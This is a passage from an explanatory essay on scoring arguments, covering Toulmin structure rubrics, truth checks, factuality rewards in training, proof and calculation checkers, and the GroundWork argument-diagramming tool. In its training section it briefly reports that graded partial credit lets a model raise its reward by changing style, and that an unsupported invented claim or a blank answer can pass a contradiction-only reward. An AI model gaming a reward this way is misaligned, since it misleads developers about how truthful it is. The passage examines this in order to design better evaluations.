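| Total without the rule | 27 | 18 |
| Accuracy mark | 0 | 3 |
| Result with the rule | Fails, 0 | Passes, 18 |

The rule doesn't help if the scorer believes that 91 is prime, because that scorer would still pass the false argument with full marks. If nobody has checked the text's accuracy, it should have no total, because readers could easily mistake a provisional 27 out of 27 for a pass.

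Developers can build a similar rule into training. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward of 1 if a judge found no contradiction between its answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. This reduced the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3 per cent, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. On short questions, wrong answers fell from 60.6 to 27.6 per cent, largely because the model said "I don't know" more often.

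A graded reward, based on the share of claims the sources supported, harmed the model's other abilities more than an all-or-nothing reward did. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 22.8 per cent under the graded reward and 1.4 per cent under the all-or-nothing one. The researchers think partial credit lets a model gain points by changing its style. Checking the whole answer at once was also two to four times faster than checking it claim by claim.

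The all-or-nothing reward penalises only contradictions, so an invented road-safety study that no web page mentions would still earn the full reward. So would a blank answer. To keep answers informative, the researchers relied on a separate penalty for letting the model drift too far from its original version.

### Calculation and proof checkers

A program can replace the judge for arithmetic claims. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which checks financial claims using figures from companies' official filings and a solver, a program that tests whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. The result covers only incorrect claims, so it doesn't show how many correct ones VeriFin would reject.

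Correct arithmetic can still mislead. "Injuries fell by 50 per cent" is true even if they fell only from two to one. *SoK* treats this as a limit on formal methods, because readers infer more from a claim than its premises support.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If it accepts a proof, the proof is correct, and a scorer can give full marks for accuracy and logic without reading it. Someone still has to confirm that the proof answers the question, but with correctness settled, they can use the rows for clarity and warrant to judge how well it explains the result. A checked proof may run to thousands of lines without showing readers why the theorem is true. Even "91 = 7 × 13", which anyone can check by multiplying, does not explain how to find out whether 97 is prime.

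### Reporting structure and truth separately

A single total, even with a minimum, doesn't show why a mark is low. It is clearer to report the points for Toulmin's six parts alongside the result of the truth check. The argument about 91 gets 18 out of 18 for structure but makes a false claim, while the correct reply gets 6 out of 18 and makes a true one.

Readers can use the truth result to decide whether to rely on the answer. Editors and developers can use the structure score to see what a reader would find missing, such as a reason for a rule or a limit on a claim. The score can also show whether a new prompt has made a model's explanations more complete. Anyone choosing between the two answers about 91 should look only at the truth result, but a teacher might ask the writer of the correct reply to explain how they found the 7.

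For a large set of answers, the average structure score should appear next to the number of claims that were true, false and uncheckable. An evaluator can then see whether false answers score higher on structure than true ones. If they do, the structure score is misleading on those questions and should not decide which answers people see first.

### Questions without an answer key

A scorer can't check some claims when reading them, but can usually check parts of the argument. A forecast that bike lanes will reduce injuries next year rests on past injury figures, which the scorer can check against the city's records. If someone records the forecast with its date, it can be checked later. In an ethical argument, no record can settle how much a cyclist's safety matters compared with a shopkeeper's income, but a scorer can look up whether the shopkeeper lost income.

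Naming expected errors in the rubric partly works for strategy. In one *KWBench* task, a buyer offers to acquire a company and demands an answer within 48 hours. Models tended to calculate what the company was worth and compare it with the price, without asking why the buyer was in a hurry. Maloo argues that people can agree this is a mistake even if they disagree about the best response. That is often true, but the rubric is also based on the assumption that a rational buyer would not overpay. Real buyers sometimes do, so a response that allowed for this could give good advice and still score 0.

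When there is no truth check for the conclusion, a structure score can still help an editor find missing parts or decide what to ask the author next. It should not be used to rank answers by how believable they are, or as the only reward in training. The label should make this plain:

> The argument scored 15 out of 18 for structure. Two of its three factual grounds were confirmed, and the third could not be checked. Its conclusion is a forecast that cannot be checked yet, and the structure score does not measure whether that forecast is likely to be right.

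For questions like these, Toulmin's parts may be more useful for inspecting an argument than for scoring it. In GroundWork, Vink and colleagues' editing system, a language model extracts claims, grounds and the other parts from a set of documents and displays them as a linked diagram. A person can rearrange the links, mark a part as confirmed, questioned or rejected, and temporarily remove a piece of evidence to see whether the claim still holds without it. The model can suggest changes, but only the person can accept them.

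The researchers illustrate the system with three scenarios of their own. In the medical one, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The system finds 16 pieces of evidence for the claim and 4 against it, but 12 of the 16 come from studies of mice. In a trial in patients, adding the drug gave no extra benefit. Tumours responded in 27.7 per cent of patients who received it and 36.0 per cent of those who did not. The broad claim needed a warrant that results in mice carry over to people, but none of the documents stated one. The researcher therefore narrows the claim to mice. The original argument would have earned full marks for its grounds under a criterion that checks only whether grounds are present.

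In another scenario, the analyst tries to forecast whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. The analyst enters both answers and compares the evidence for each. Most of the evidence fits both because it describes the present shortage and gives little indication of how fast new factories could open. The analyst ends with a list of developments to watch instead of a verdict.

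The evidence from users is limited to four professionals, who each tried GroundWork in one guided session of about an hour and related it to their own work. They recognised Toulmin's parts but used them in different orders. The lawyer usually starts from a claim, while the consultant collects fragments until a picture emerges. The consultant also worried about letting the system organise documents, because organising them was a way of learning what they contained. Vink and colleagues did not measure whether the system improved anyone's conclusions, and they caution that a coherent diagram still needs to be examined and does not show that the reasoning is sound.
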